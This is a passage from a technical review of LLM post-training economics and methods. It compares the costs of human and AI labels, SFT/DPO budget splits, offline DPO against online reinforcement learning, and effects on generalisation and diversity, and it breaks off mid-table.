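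*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, gives costs for two real cases. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing for some 140,000 training samples, or $3.57 each. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost $360 for 600 samples, or $0.60 each. These per-sample costs are about 12,000 and 2,000 times the top of Wang and colleagues' range.

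Zhu and Kang still conclude that human data cost 28 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. But they assume a person would charge about $100 per sample, and they don't report that either developer paid this. At $0.67 per sample, computing would have cost five times as much as the data for MiniMax-M1 and about the same for SkyRL-SQL. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the samples need an expert.

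They also estimate that, across the industry, the main labelling companies' 2024 revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. This ratio probably overstates the share of spending that goes to labels. The revenues came from all the companies' customers, while the computing figure covers only the final training runs of a handful of models, without the experiments and failed runs before them.

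Online training also multiplies the number of judgements. With 10,000 prompts, eight responses to each and five passes over the prompts, a policy produces 400,000 responses. Scoring them all with Opus 5.5 would cost about $1,800, assuming each score costs half as much as a comparison because the model reads only one response. Human scoring would cost $40,000 even at ten cents a response, and training would have to wait for it. A reward model avoids both this cost and the delay because developers buy its human labels only once.

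### Demonstrations or comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked the results on smaller models from the same families.

| Task | How they measured quality |
|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-4o's comparisons with reference summaries |
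| Helpful answers | GPT-4o's comparisons with reference answers |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval, whose instructions a program can check |
| Grade-school maths | Accuracy on GSM8K |

The study tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, SFT received all of the examples, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none, and the rest were preference pairs. Within a task, both kinds of data came from people or both came from models, so the comparison did not confuse the type of data with its source. The two stages used separate prompts because reusing them had lowered performance in early tests. A real budget therefore has to cover two sets of prompts, a cost the study leaves out.

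With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, a mixture of SFT and preference data worked best, and the best share of preference data tended to grow with the budget. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. On maths, though, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone.

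A preference pair adds relatively little when the budget is small because DPO can only make the policy favour some kinds of response it already produces over others. Demonstrations first have to make the right kind of response common. After that, more demonstrations repeat much of what the model has already learned, while the model can also learn from a comparison what to avoid. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it directly.

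The ranking also depends on prices. Raghavendra and colleagues replotted their results for maths and instruction-following, assuming that a demonstration cost 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a preference label. SFT kept its advantage only on small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels. In most other cases, extra money helped more when spent on preference labels, after some SFT.

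Their evidence for the human price ratio is thin. They take $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration from a 2021 paper on building language benchmarks, and $0.67 for a comparison from Lee and colleagues' price-list estimate. These prices are for different tasks in different years, and they put the cost of a demonstration at 0.75 to 1.5 times that of a comparison. For expert work the ratio could be far higher. At $45 an hour, a three-hour writing task costs $135 and a 12-minute comparison, the time that Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators needed, costs $9, which is a ratio of 15 to 1.

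### Why DPO needs some SFT first

Only the mixture with no SFT did badly throughout. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summaries and instruction-following, but only modestly at maths. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

With a budget of 10,000 maths examples for Llama 3.1 8B, moving 1,000 of them from DPO to SFT raised performance substantially. The researchers estimated the benefit of such a small SFT share at 15% to 20% on tests like GSM8K. Instruction-following improved more gradually as the SFT share grew.

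One problem from the test shows what went wrong. A shopper chooses between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost five dollars less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the heels cost $99 together and the boots cost $104.

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | "$200", with no working |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | Correct steps until the last, which subtracts 5 instead of adding it: $94 |
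| DPO on 10,000 examples | A few wrong steps, then the same line over and over |
| SFT on 1,000, then DPO on 9,000 | Correct steps and the right answer, $104 |

The researchers read 50 such answers from each model. The base model often gave a bare number even when instructed to use numbered steps. After DPO alone, the model gave some reasoning but didn't learn the format, and its rambling answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. When SFT came before DPO, the average was 446.

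They suggest that the reference model is the cause. DPO discourages large departures from it, so a base model that rarely reasons in steps is a poor starting point for learning to do so. Lowering β, which weakens this restraint, improved the maths score only slightly, suggesting that the restraint is just part of the explanation.

The preference pairs may also have contributed. A Llama model already trained with SFT on 1,000 maths solutions wrote the candidates, so both responses in a pair would often have used the step-by-step format, and DPO learns little from a feature that both share. The "DPO only" runs also relied indirectly on those 1,000 demonstrations, which are missing from their budget.

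Preference methods do not always need SFT to avoid the cold-start problem. KTO had the same difficulty in these maths experiments, but in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests it had worked without SFT on larger Llama models and more general data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could also do without SFT, because training could directly reinforce any of its own answers that happened to contain good reasoning, which DPO on fixed pairs cannot do.

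*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a loosely similar result in statistical theory for the simpler problem of estimating a quantity from a mixture of true labels and cheaper preferences. It shows that the estimate goes wrong without a share of true labels, and that preferences are worth buying only if they are informative enough for their price.

### A range of good splits

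Finding the best split for a large model by trial and error requires training the model many times. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the range of splits that come close to the best one, and asked whether they could use a small model to find that range for a large one.

Let *r* be the share of the budget that goes to SFT and *P*(*r*) the score of the resulting model. The near-optimal region for a tolerance ε contains every split that scores within that fraction of the best:

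$$R_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1] \;:\; P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\Big\}$$

Suppose a model scores 60, 70, 72, 71 and 66 when SFT gets 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget. With a 5% tolerance, any score of at least 68.4 is near-optimal, so the near-optimal region runs from 25% to 75% and has a width of 0.5. A 2% tolerance narrows the region to 50% to 75%, and a 10% tolerance widens it to 25% to 100%.

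The study used the same four tasks and five splits as *Balancing the Budget*, with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. It measured quality more crudely on two of the tasks, scoring summaries by word overlap with a reference summary and helpfulness with a small reward model. The second stage was DPO in most runs and GRPO in others, with rewards from automatic checks or a reward model. Results from fewer than 5,000 examples were erratic, so the main analysis covers budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples.

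With a 10% tolerance, the region covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits for most tasks on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It was generally wider for larger models, partly because 10% of a high score is more points than 10% of a low one. When the tolerance was fixed in points instead, the region still widened for Qwen but less so for Llama, and for Llama on maths it shrank to a single split at 8B.

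A wide region can also mean that training had little effect, because if no split helps much, every split is close to the best. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and only about 2.3 afterwards.

A 10% tolerance in score corresponds to a much larger difference in data. Under the 2024 power law for SFT on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's accuracy grows with the number of examples to the power 1/7.66, so the model would score 10% below the peak with only 45% of the data (0.9<sup>7.66</sup>) and 5% below it with 67%. A split at the edge of the near-optimal region may therefore lower quality only slightly while wasting a third or more of the money. This helps to reconcile the two studies, since a difference in score that Wang and colleagues would call near-optimal can be the same one that Raghavendra and colleagues describe as a fourfold saving in data.

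To test whether a region carries over from a small model to a large one, Wang and colleagues measured the overlap:

$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{|R_\varepsilon(\text{small}) \cap R_\varepsilon(\text{large})|}{|R_\varepsilon(\text{small})|}$$

If splits of 25%, 50% and 75% are near-optimal for the small model, but only 50% and 75% are for the large one, *T* is 2/3. The single best split did not transfer reliably from small models to large ones, particularly among the Qwen 2.5 models. For both DPO and GRPO, the near-optimal region transferred much better, although the GRPO results fluctuated more.

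They turn this into a procedure:

1. Train the smallest model in the family on all five splits, using the full budget that the large model will have.
2. Choose a tolerance of 5% to 10%.
3. Find the small model's near-optimal region and use its midpoint for the large model.

On Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8B, the chosen split scored within 5% of the large model's best in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%. Because the regions are so wide, dividing the money equally might work without the procedure, so the researchers checked how often each approach gave a near-optimal split.

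| Task and models | Tolerance | Small-model search | Always half SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instructions, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instructions, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

At the stricter tolerance, an equal split was often a poor guess. Using a 1B model to search for a good split took about 100 minutes on one GPU and cost $2.10, the same as a single 8B run on 10,000 examples. Trying all five splits on the 8B model would have taken about 500 minutes.

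This procedure saves computing but not labels. To test an all-SFT split and an all-DPO split at a budget of 10,000, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, which is twice the budget. With human labels at $0.67 each, the search would cost an extra $6,700 to save about $6 of computing. The procedure makes sense when both datasets already exist or a model can supply them cheaply. A developer could perhaps run the search on AI labels and then buy human labels in the resulting proportion, but the study used the same data for both models and didn't test this.

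Wang and colleagues also varied the price of a demonstration, from one to ten times that of a preference pair, mainly on maths. The region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, and it still carried over from small models to large ones. They take this to mean that developers have more freedom in choosing a split when demonstrations are expensive. They left out spending nothing on SFT because it consistently did worse than the other splits.

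When demonstrations were cheap, there was much less room for error in choosing the split. On maths, the range of splits within tolerance shrank to a single split for the 1B model at every tolerance tested, and reached a width of only 0.25 for the 8B model at 10%. If the budget is GPU time instead of money, SFT uses less of it per example, because DPO takes two to three times as long.

These results cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, budgets of up to about 15,000 examples and one task at a time, with training data that closely matched the test data. A general assistant has to learn many tasks together, and training on one can help or harm another. Most runs used a single random seed, though a check with three seeds on two tasks gave similar results. All the runs used LoRA, and none used PPO.

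### Dividing $10,000

The table shows what $10,000 buys at each of the prices above. The expert rows assume three hours per task and count only the worker's pay.

| Item | Price | Number for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's prompt, answer and criteria (2026) | $1,200 | 8 |
| Copywriter's prompt, answer and criteria (2026) | $135 | 74 |
| Human comparison of summaries (2023 price list) | $0.67 | 14,900 |
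| AI comparison, GPT-4 (2023 price list) | $0.057 | 175,000 |
| AI comparison, Opus 5.5 (2026 price list) | $0.0091 | 1.1 million |
| AI demonstration in maths, GPT-4o (2025, paid) | $0.0023 | 4.3 million |
| AI preference label in maths, GPT-4o (2025, paid) | $0.0011 | 9.1 million |
| AI comparison, Haiku 5.5 (2026 price list) | $0.00023 | 44 million |

Now suppose that a developer wants human data for a simple task, and that a demonstration costs $1.00 and a comparison $0.67.

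| Share spent on SFT | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 11,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 13,400 |

Every row contains at least 10,000 items, well past the point where SFT alone was best. Raghavendra and colleagues' results favour the 25% row, which provides enough demonstrations to avoid a cold start and leaves the rest of the budget for comparisons. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the neighbouring rows would probably not be much worse. Training an 8B model on the data would cost less than $5 at their rates, so the cost of computing doesn't affect the choice.

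The same sum buys much less data when experts do the labelling. At $135 for a demonstration and $9 for a comparison, spending 25% on SFT buys 18 demonstrations and 833 comparisons, while spending everything on SFT buys 74 demonstrations. Neither study tested a price ratio as high as 15 to 1. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that SFT does better below 1,000 examples doesn't settle which option is better either, because the 25% split replaces 56 demonstrations with 833 comparisons.

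If the developer also used AI labels, it could spend $1,000 on 1,000 human demonstrations, $8,000 on 11,900 human comparisons and the last $1,000 on 110,000 comparisons by Opus 5.5. People would label about one pair in ten, a larger share than the 6% to 7% in Xu and colleagues' experiments with hard pairs. Doubling the AI labels would cost only another $1,000, so accuracy rather than price would limit how many are worth buying.

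## Output quality of DPO against online reinforcement learning

Most of the budget experiments used DPO for the preference stage because it takes little compute. It is hard to tell from published comparisons how much output quality is lost by using it, because moving from DPO to PPO or GRPO usually changes the loss, but also changes how recent the training responses are and often who labels them.

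### The 2024 comparisons

In early 2024, DPO models had many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was better or whether researchers were implementing PPO poorly.

They proved that any policy PPO could reach, using a reward model fitted to the data, also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. In their counter-example, a policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss while giving 90% of its probability to a response that nobody has judged and that has zero probability under the reference model. PPO can't produce that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the penalty limits how much probability PPO moves to such responses but doesn't prevent it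 entirely.

In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model overrated some missing responses, but PPO kept them rare because its KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates. On the SafeRLHF safety comparisons, DPO improved when the researchers reduced the mismatch between the model's responses and those in the dataset.

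PPO worked best with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. With these settings, it beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34B model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems when it could submit ten of 1,000 generated programs for each. Xu and colleagues' headline comparison is with AlphaCode, a separate 41B model that solved 16.4%, so the gap doesn't measure PPO's lead over DPO.

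*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found a clear advantage for online methods and tested possible causes. Neither the coverage of the offline data nor its quality could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better at picking the preferred response from a pair, while those trained online were better at writing responses.

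*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Ivison and others, as agreeing that online training can reach higher output quality. Each study covered only two or three algorithms, and neither showed whether the ranking holds as models grow.

### One study across four model sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the runs used the same software and started from the Instruct versions, which had already been through post-training. The training problems came from GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark. SFT used the benchmark's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs built from a model's own attempts (self-play). The online method was a version of GRPO that sampled four answers per problem.

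The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response's length.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

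At 1.5B parameters, online training beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9, but it was not reliable. A version of GRPO that weighs whole responses instead of tokens scored 39.6% at the same size, and another version scored only 5.2%.

The ranking of SFT and DPO reverses between 3B and 7B. Only the 7B runs in the table used LoRA, but LoRA made little difference in a separate test at 3B, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal. A simpler possibility is that a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has little to learn from the reference solutions. Li did not run GRPO at 3B or 7B because each online run needed two GPUs, so the study can't show whether online training keeps its lead at the size where DPO does best.

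The scores also depend heavily on answer format. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the exact format, but 62.9% when the grader accepted the right number in any form. Lenient grading also changes the 7B ranking.

| Method at 7B | Exact format | Any format |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

DPO's lead over SFT falls from 7.4 points to 4.7, and SimPO's falls from 9.4 to 0.7. SimPO therefore ranks first at 7B mostly because of its formatting, while DPO keeps a real advantage over SFT.

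The differences almost disappear outside the trained task. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the 1.5B models scored 27.0% after SFT, 26.6% after GRPO and 26.5% after DPO. Their averages on three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense were within half a point of one another and within 0.3 points of the starting model's. A nine-point gain on GSM8K therefore shows how well a method fits a model to GSM8K, but is weak evidence of how good an assistant the method would produce.

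Li also trained DPO and 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, with five runs of each. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the difference wasn't significant after Li corrected for 19 comparisons. Li puts the chance of detecting a one-point difference at 80%, which can't be right if a four-point difference wasn't significant. Each variant also ran with its default settings. The experiment is good evidence against large gains from changing the DPO loss, but it could easily have missed modest ones.

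### Fresh responses or a different algorithm

Li's online and offline runs differed in both the algorithm and the age of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two by running DPO on responses of different ages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses from a second copy of the model, and varied how many updates passed before that copy received the latest weights. Training is offline if the copy is never refreshed, fully online if it is refreshed after every update, and semi-online for anything in between.

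For maths, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a right answer with a wrong one. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the best with the worst. GRPO used the same checks and scores directly. The table gives accuracy on 500 maths problems and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Maths | AlpacaEval |
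|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | not run |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not run | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 55.0% |

Refreshing the responses added about 5 points on maths and over 20 on open-ended requests, with no change to the DPO loss. Replacing DPO with GRPO gave no consistent improvement. GRPO did worse than online DPO on AlpacaEval, and which method did better on the Arena-Hard test depended on which GPT-4 model was the judge. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage in earlier comparisons may therefore come from training on recent responses, which DPO can also do.

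The responses don't have to be very recent. Refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well on maths as refreshing them after every update. Even the offline responses came from the starting model, so they matched the policy when training began and became outdated later.

Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained an online policy with five rounds of DPO, using a reward model to label new pairs each round, and an offline policy with five passes over the pairs from the first round. The online policy improved significantly, while the offline policy stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

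The online policy was also trained on five times as many labelled pairs, so the freshness of its data may not explain the whole difference. In their general chat test with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was smaller. Offline DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes. Online DPO reached 39.8% after one round, below the final offline result, and 45.4% after three.

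Liu and colleagues gave online and offline training the same number of examples and scored both datasets with the same reward model. The online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of the offline versions. The offline responses came from other models, so the datasets differed in which models wrote the responses as well as in how old the responses were. The result still shows that online training can do better without more examples.

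### When people label only the fixed pairs

In these experiments, a program or reward model labelled both the old and the new responses, so new labels were free and no less accurate than the old ones. When people provide the labels instead, DPO learns directly from their choices, while online training has to rely on a reward model's predictions of those choices.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, on the 170,000 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, starting from Qwen2.5 7B after SFT. As DPO moved the policy away from its starting point, the policy kept getting better at predicting people's choices on unseen pairs, but its win rate against the SFT model peaked and then fell. The Google DeepMind researchers had described the same split between classifying and writing. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout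 the range tested. However, DPO had the higher win rate when the policy was still close to the starting model, which suggests that direct human labels are the better signal until the policy drifts too far.

Ultra-DPO tries to use both signals. Each update applies the ordinary DPO loss to a human-labelled pair, then samples two new responses to the same prompt. No person or reward model labels them. The method scores them with DPO's implicit reward instead, so it doesn't need a separate collection of unlabelled prompts. With ρ again standing for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, a new response's score is

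$$s(y) = \beta_1\big[\rho(y) - \bar\rho\,\big] - \beta_2\,\rho(y)$$

where ρ̄ is the average log-ratio of the two new responses, β<sub>1</sub> is the usual DPO setting and β<sub>2</sub> is a smaller KL penalty. Suppose the policy writes two new Moon accounts with log-ratios of +2 and −1, and β<sub>1</sub> is 0.05 and β<sub>2</sub> 0.005. The scores are 0.065 and −0.070, so training makes the first account more likely and the second less likely. The extra term strengthens changes that DPO has already begun to make and extends them to the policy's own responses. It has a weight of only 0.03 relative to the DPO loss.

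The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled and come from policies trained on UltraFeedback's AI labels.

| Method | HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% |

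With Ultra-DPO excluded, neither the online nor the offline methods were consistently better. Offline DPO beat PPO, GRPO and its own online version on the human-labelled data, although PPO's results varied by about three points between runs. The most likely reason these results differ from Lanchantin and colleagues' is the reward model, which was trained on the same pairs as DPO and added its own errors. Those errors could cancel the benefit of training on fresh responses. When the online policies moved far enough from the SFT model, their implicit rewards matched people's choices less than half the time.

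The result also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO always outperformed DPO. The two studies used different models and PPO settings, and no experiment here shows which difference explains the conflict.

Ultra-DPO did best on both datasets, and again in a smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B and a third dataset, where it won 69.3% of comparisons, while DPO won 65.8% and GRPO won 62.6%. When trained on half of the HH-RLHF labels, it outperformed every other method trained on all of them. However, He and colleagues' search ranges allowed 100 combinations of settings for Ultra-DPO, compared with 24 for DPO and 15 for PPO, so more thorough tuning may explain part of its lead.

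The implicit reward is also unreliable on new responses. It agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60% of pairs generated by the policy early in training and on 55% by the end. Relying on it too heavily caused the win rate to collapse. When the researchers raised its weight from 0.03 to 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%. With a weight of 0.10, it ended at 2.2%.

### Why online training helps

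Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to coverage, because an improving policy makes each new batch of labels more informative. This explanation fits the gains from refreshing responses. If it is right, offline training should stall, as it did on the Reddit summaries. The Google DeepMind tests suggest that coverage isn't the full explanation, since differences in the offline data couldn't account for the gap by themselves.

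Another explanation, which Liu and colleagues credit to a 2025 paper by Swamy and others, is that online methods search a simpler set of policies. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn what a good answer looks like from relatively few labels. On this account, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that score well under some simple reward model, while offline training has to find a good policy without narrowing the search this way.

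Data from He and colleagues partly support this. With DPO-style training, accuracy at predicting human choices stopped improving after about half of the HH-RLHF labels, but the win rate kept rising well beyond that point, so the policy learned to judge responses before it had finished learning to write them. However, that judgement transferred poorly to the policy's own responses. A clearer test would vary how much easier judging is than writing while keeping everything else the same, but none of the experiments described here does that.

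Liu and colleagues propose a psychological explanation based on prospect theory, which holds that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. In their example, a gamble pays $50 with 60% probability and $100 with 20%, and a person might treat these probabilities as 50% and 30%. They argue that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people feel they are. Samples from the current policy come closer to that than old data does. Liu and colleagues also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of the same distortion.

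If so, fresh responses aren't essential, and old data should work when training handles them in the right way. Liu and colleagues made two changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO:

- They regularly replaced the reference model with the policy as it stood before the latest update.
- They limited the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

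With these changes, Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on offline data matched the online versions of all three methods on AlpacaEval. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the gain, but the limit was necessary to close the gap. On maths, Qwen2.5 1.5B did significantly worse when GRPO collected new responses every 64 updates instead of every update. With the same 64-update delay, the modified GRPO reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as the fully online run.

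This is the strongest evidence against the view that a policy has to learn from its own fresh samples. Coverage could still matter, though. The old data had to resemble responses the policy might write, because the method worked poorly on responses to which the starting model assigned very low probability.

The experiments give less support to the psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues assumed that people misjudge a model's outputs as they misjudge gambles, and they used an AI judge, GPT-4.1, rather than people to compare the responses. A moving reference model and a limit on large changes could also help by keeping each update small while letting the policy change more over many updates. The same techniques helped on maths, where a program checks the answer and human perception of probability doesn't affect the score.

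### What the online gain costs

Estimates of how much computing online training adds vary widely.

| Experiment | Offline | Online | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B, maths | DPO: 0.33 GPU-hours | GRPO: 2.8 GPU-hours | 8.5 |
| He and colleagues, 7B, dialogue | DPO: 18.7 GPU-hours | GRPO: 30.6 GPU-hours | 1.6 |
| He and colleagues, 7B, dialogue | DPO: 18.7 GPU-hours | PPO: 58.1 GPU-hours | 3.1 |
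| Liu and colleagues, 8B, instructions | GRPO on fixed data | GRPO | over 12, in elapsed time |

The dialogue figures include 12.5 GPU-hours for training the reward model but exclude SFT. Responses in that experiment were at most 256 tokens, which limited the compute needed to generate them. Longer reasoning answers or more samples per prompt would raise the ratio. Ultra-DPO took 27.9 GPU-hours, about 50% more than DPO, because it also generates responses, though it has no reward model to train.

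Semi-online training saves waiting time more than computation. It can still require as many responses as online training, but other machines can generate them in large batches while training continues. Liu and colleagues' modified training on fixed data saves more, taking about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO and less than a sixth as long as online GRPO.

Collecting responses less often also requires fewer labelling rounds, but a run of 1,600 updates that collects them every 64 updates would still need 25 rounds, which would involve a lot of waiting if people did the labelling.

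When people label a fixed dataset, computing costs little compared with labelling, even for the more expensive algorithms. PPO's extra 39 GPU-hours on HH-RLHF come to about $120 at the roughly $3 per GPU-hour that Li paid, while 170,000 comparisons at the $0.67 list price would cost about $114,000. Halving the number of labels would save about $57,000, so Ultra-DPO's label savings matter far more than its extra computing. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that HH-RLHF is unusually repetitive, so the label savings may not carry over to other datasets.

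## Generalisation, diversity and forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning

Most comparisons of DPO and online training test a model on prompts much like those it trained on. A model can do well on these tests and still handle unfamiliar requests badly, give nearly the same answer every time, or lose abilities it had before. In Li's runs, a nine-point gap on grade-school maths almost disappeared on other tasks, which suggests that results on familiar prompts may not carry over.

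To measure generalisation, researchers train a model on one kind of input and test it on another. The generalisation gap is how much lower the model scores on the unfamiliar kind. Suppose one model's win rate falls from 60% on familiar prompts to 45% on unfamiliar ones, and another's falls from 45% to 30%. Both have a gap of 15 points, but the first model is better on unfamiliar prompts. A claim that one method "generalises better" can therefore mean a higher score on unfamiliar inputs or a smaller drop.

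For diversity, researchers sample several responses and calculate how much they differ. For forgetting, they compare scores on unrelated benchmarks before and after training.

Some of the evidence comes from RLHF and some from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Findings about one may not hold for the other, because RLHF uses graded scores from a reward model, which can be wrong, while verifiable rewards come from a program that usually marks each output as a pass or a fail.

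### RLHF with human preferences

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, they trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested on news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models that had been trained during SFT to imitate OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and tested them on AlpacaEval and on a harder set of requests with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer.

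RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test, whether or not the prompts were familiar. The two methods had similar generalisation gaps on news articles and AlpacaEval, and RLHF's gap was much smaller only on the multi-step requests. The RLHF models tended to write longer answers, which may have raised their win rates with an AI judge. The study is good evidence that RLHF still outperforms SFT on unfamiliar prompts, but weaker evidence that its performance drops less than SFT's when prompts change.

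The researchers measured diversity on the summaries. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and averaged a diversity score *D* over the posts:

$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(\text{16 summaries of post } i)$$

Kirk and colleagues used three versions of *D*, which measure the number of distinct words and phrases, how far apart the summaries are in meaning, and how often sentences contradict or imply one another. RLHF summaries were much less diverse than SFT summaries in wording and meaning, but there was no real difference in contradictions. They also compared summaries of many different posts, taking one from each. RLHF's summaries were still slightly more alike, so the policy had moved towards a single style. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

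One possible cause is the RLHF objective, because its best policy magnifies small differences in score. At the β of 0.05 used for the summaries, a response that scores 0.1 higher than an equally likely alternative becomes 7.4 times as likely. The objective can't be the whole explanation, because a larger KL penalty should then preserve more variety, and when the researchers increased the penalty, both quality and per-input diversity fell. SFT may contribute too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures per-token predictions or finished responses.

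Loss of diversity matters for fiction and for any method that draws many samples and keeps the best. A model that has a 20% chance of solving each problem and a model that always solves the same fifth of the problems, and only those, both score 20% on a single attempt. With eight independent attempts per problem, the first reaches 83% while the second stays at 20%. Diversity can also collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links this collapse to training for too long.

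### Card games and street navigation

The best-known claim about generalisation comes from work with verifiable rewards. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game and a navigation task, each in a text version and a version with images.

In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a queen, a 2 and two 3s, one correct answer under the training rule is 10 × 3 − 2 × 3. Under the test rule, one is 12 × 2 × 3 ÷ 3.

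In the navigation task, the model follows written instructions through real streets. It was trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

Every run started from a model that had already had some SFT. The researchers then trained it further with either SFT or PPO, using equal compute for both in the tests where the rules changed. The table gives success rates on the unfamiliar versions, except for navigation with new directions, which is scored by correct steps.

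| Unfamiliar version | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
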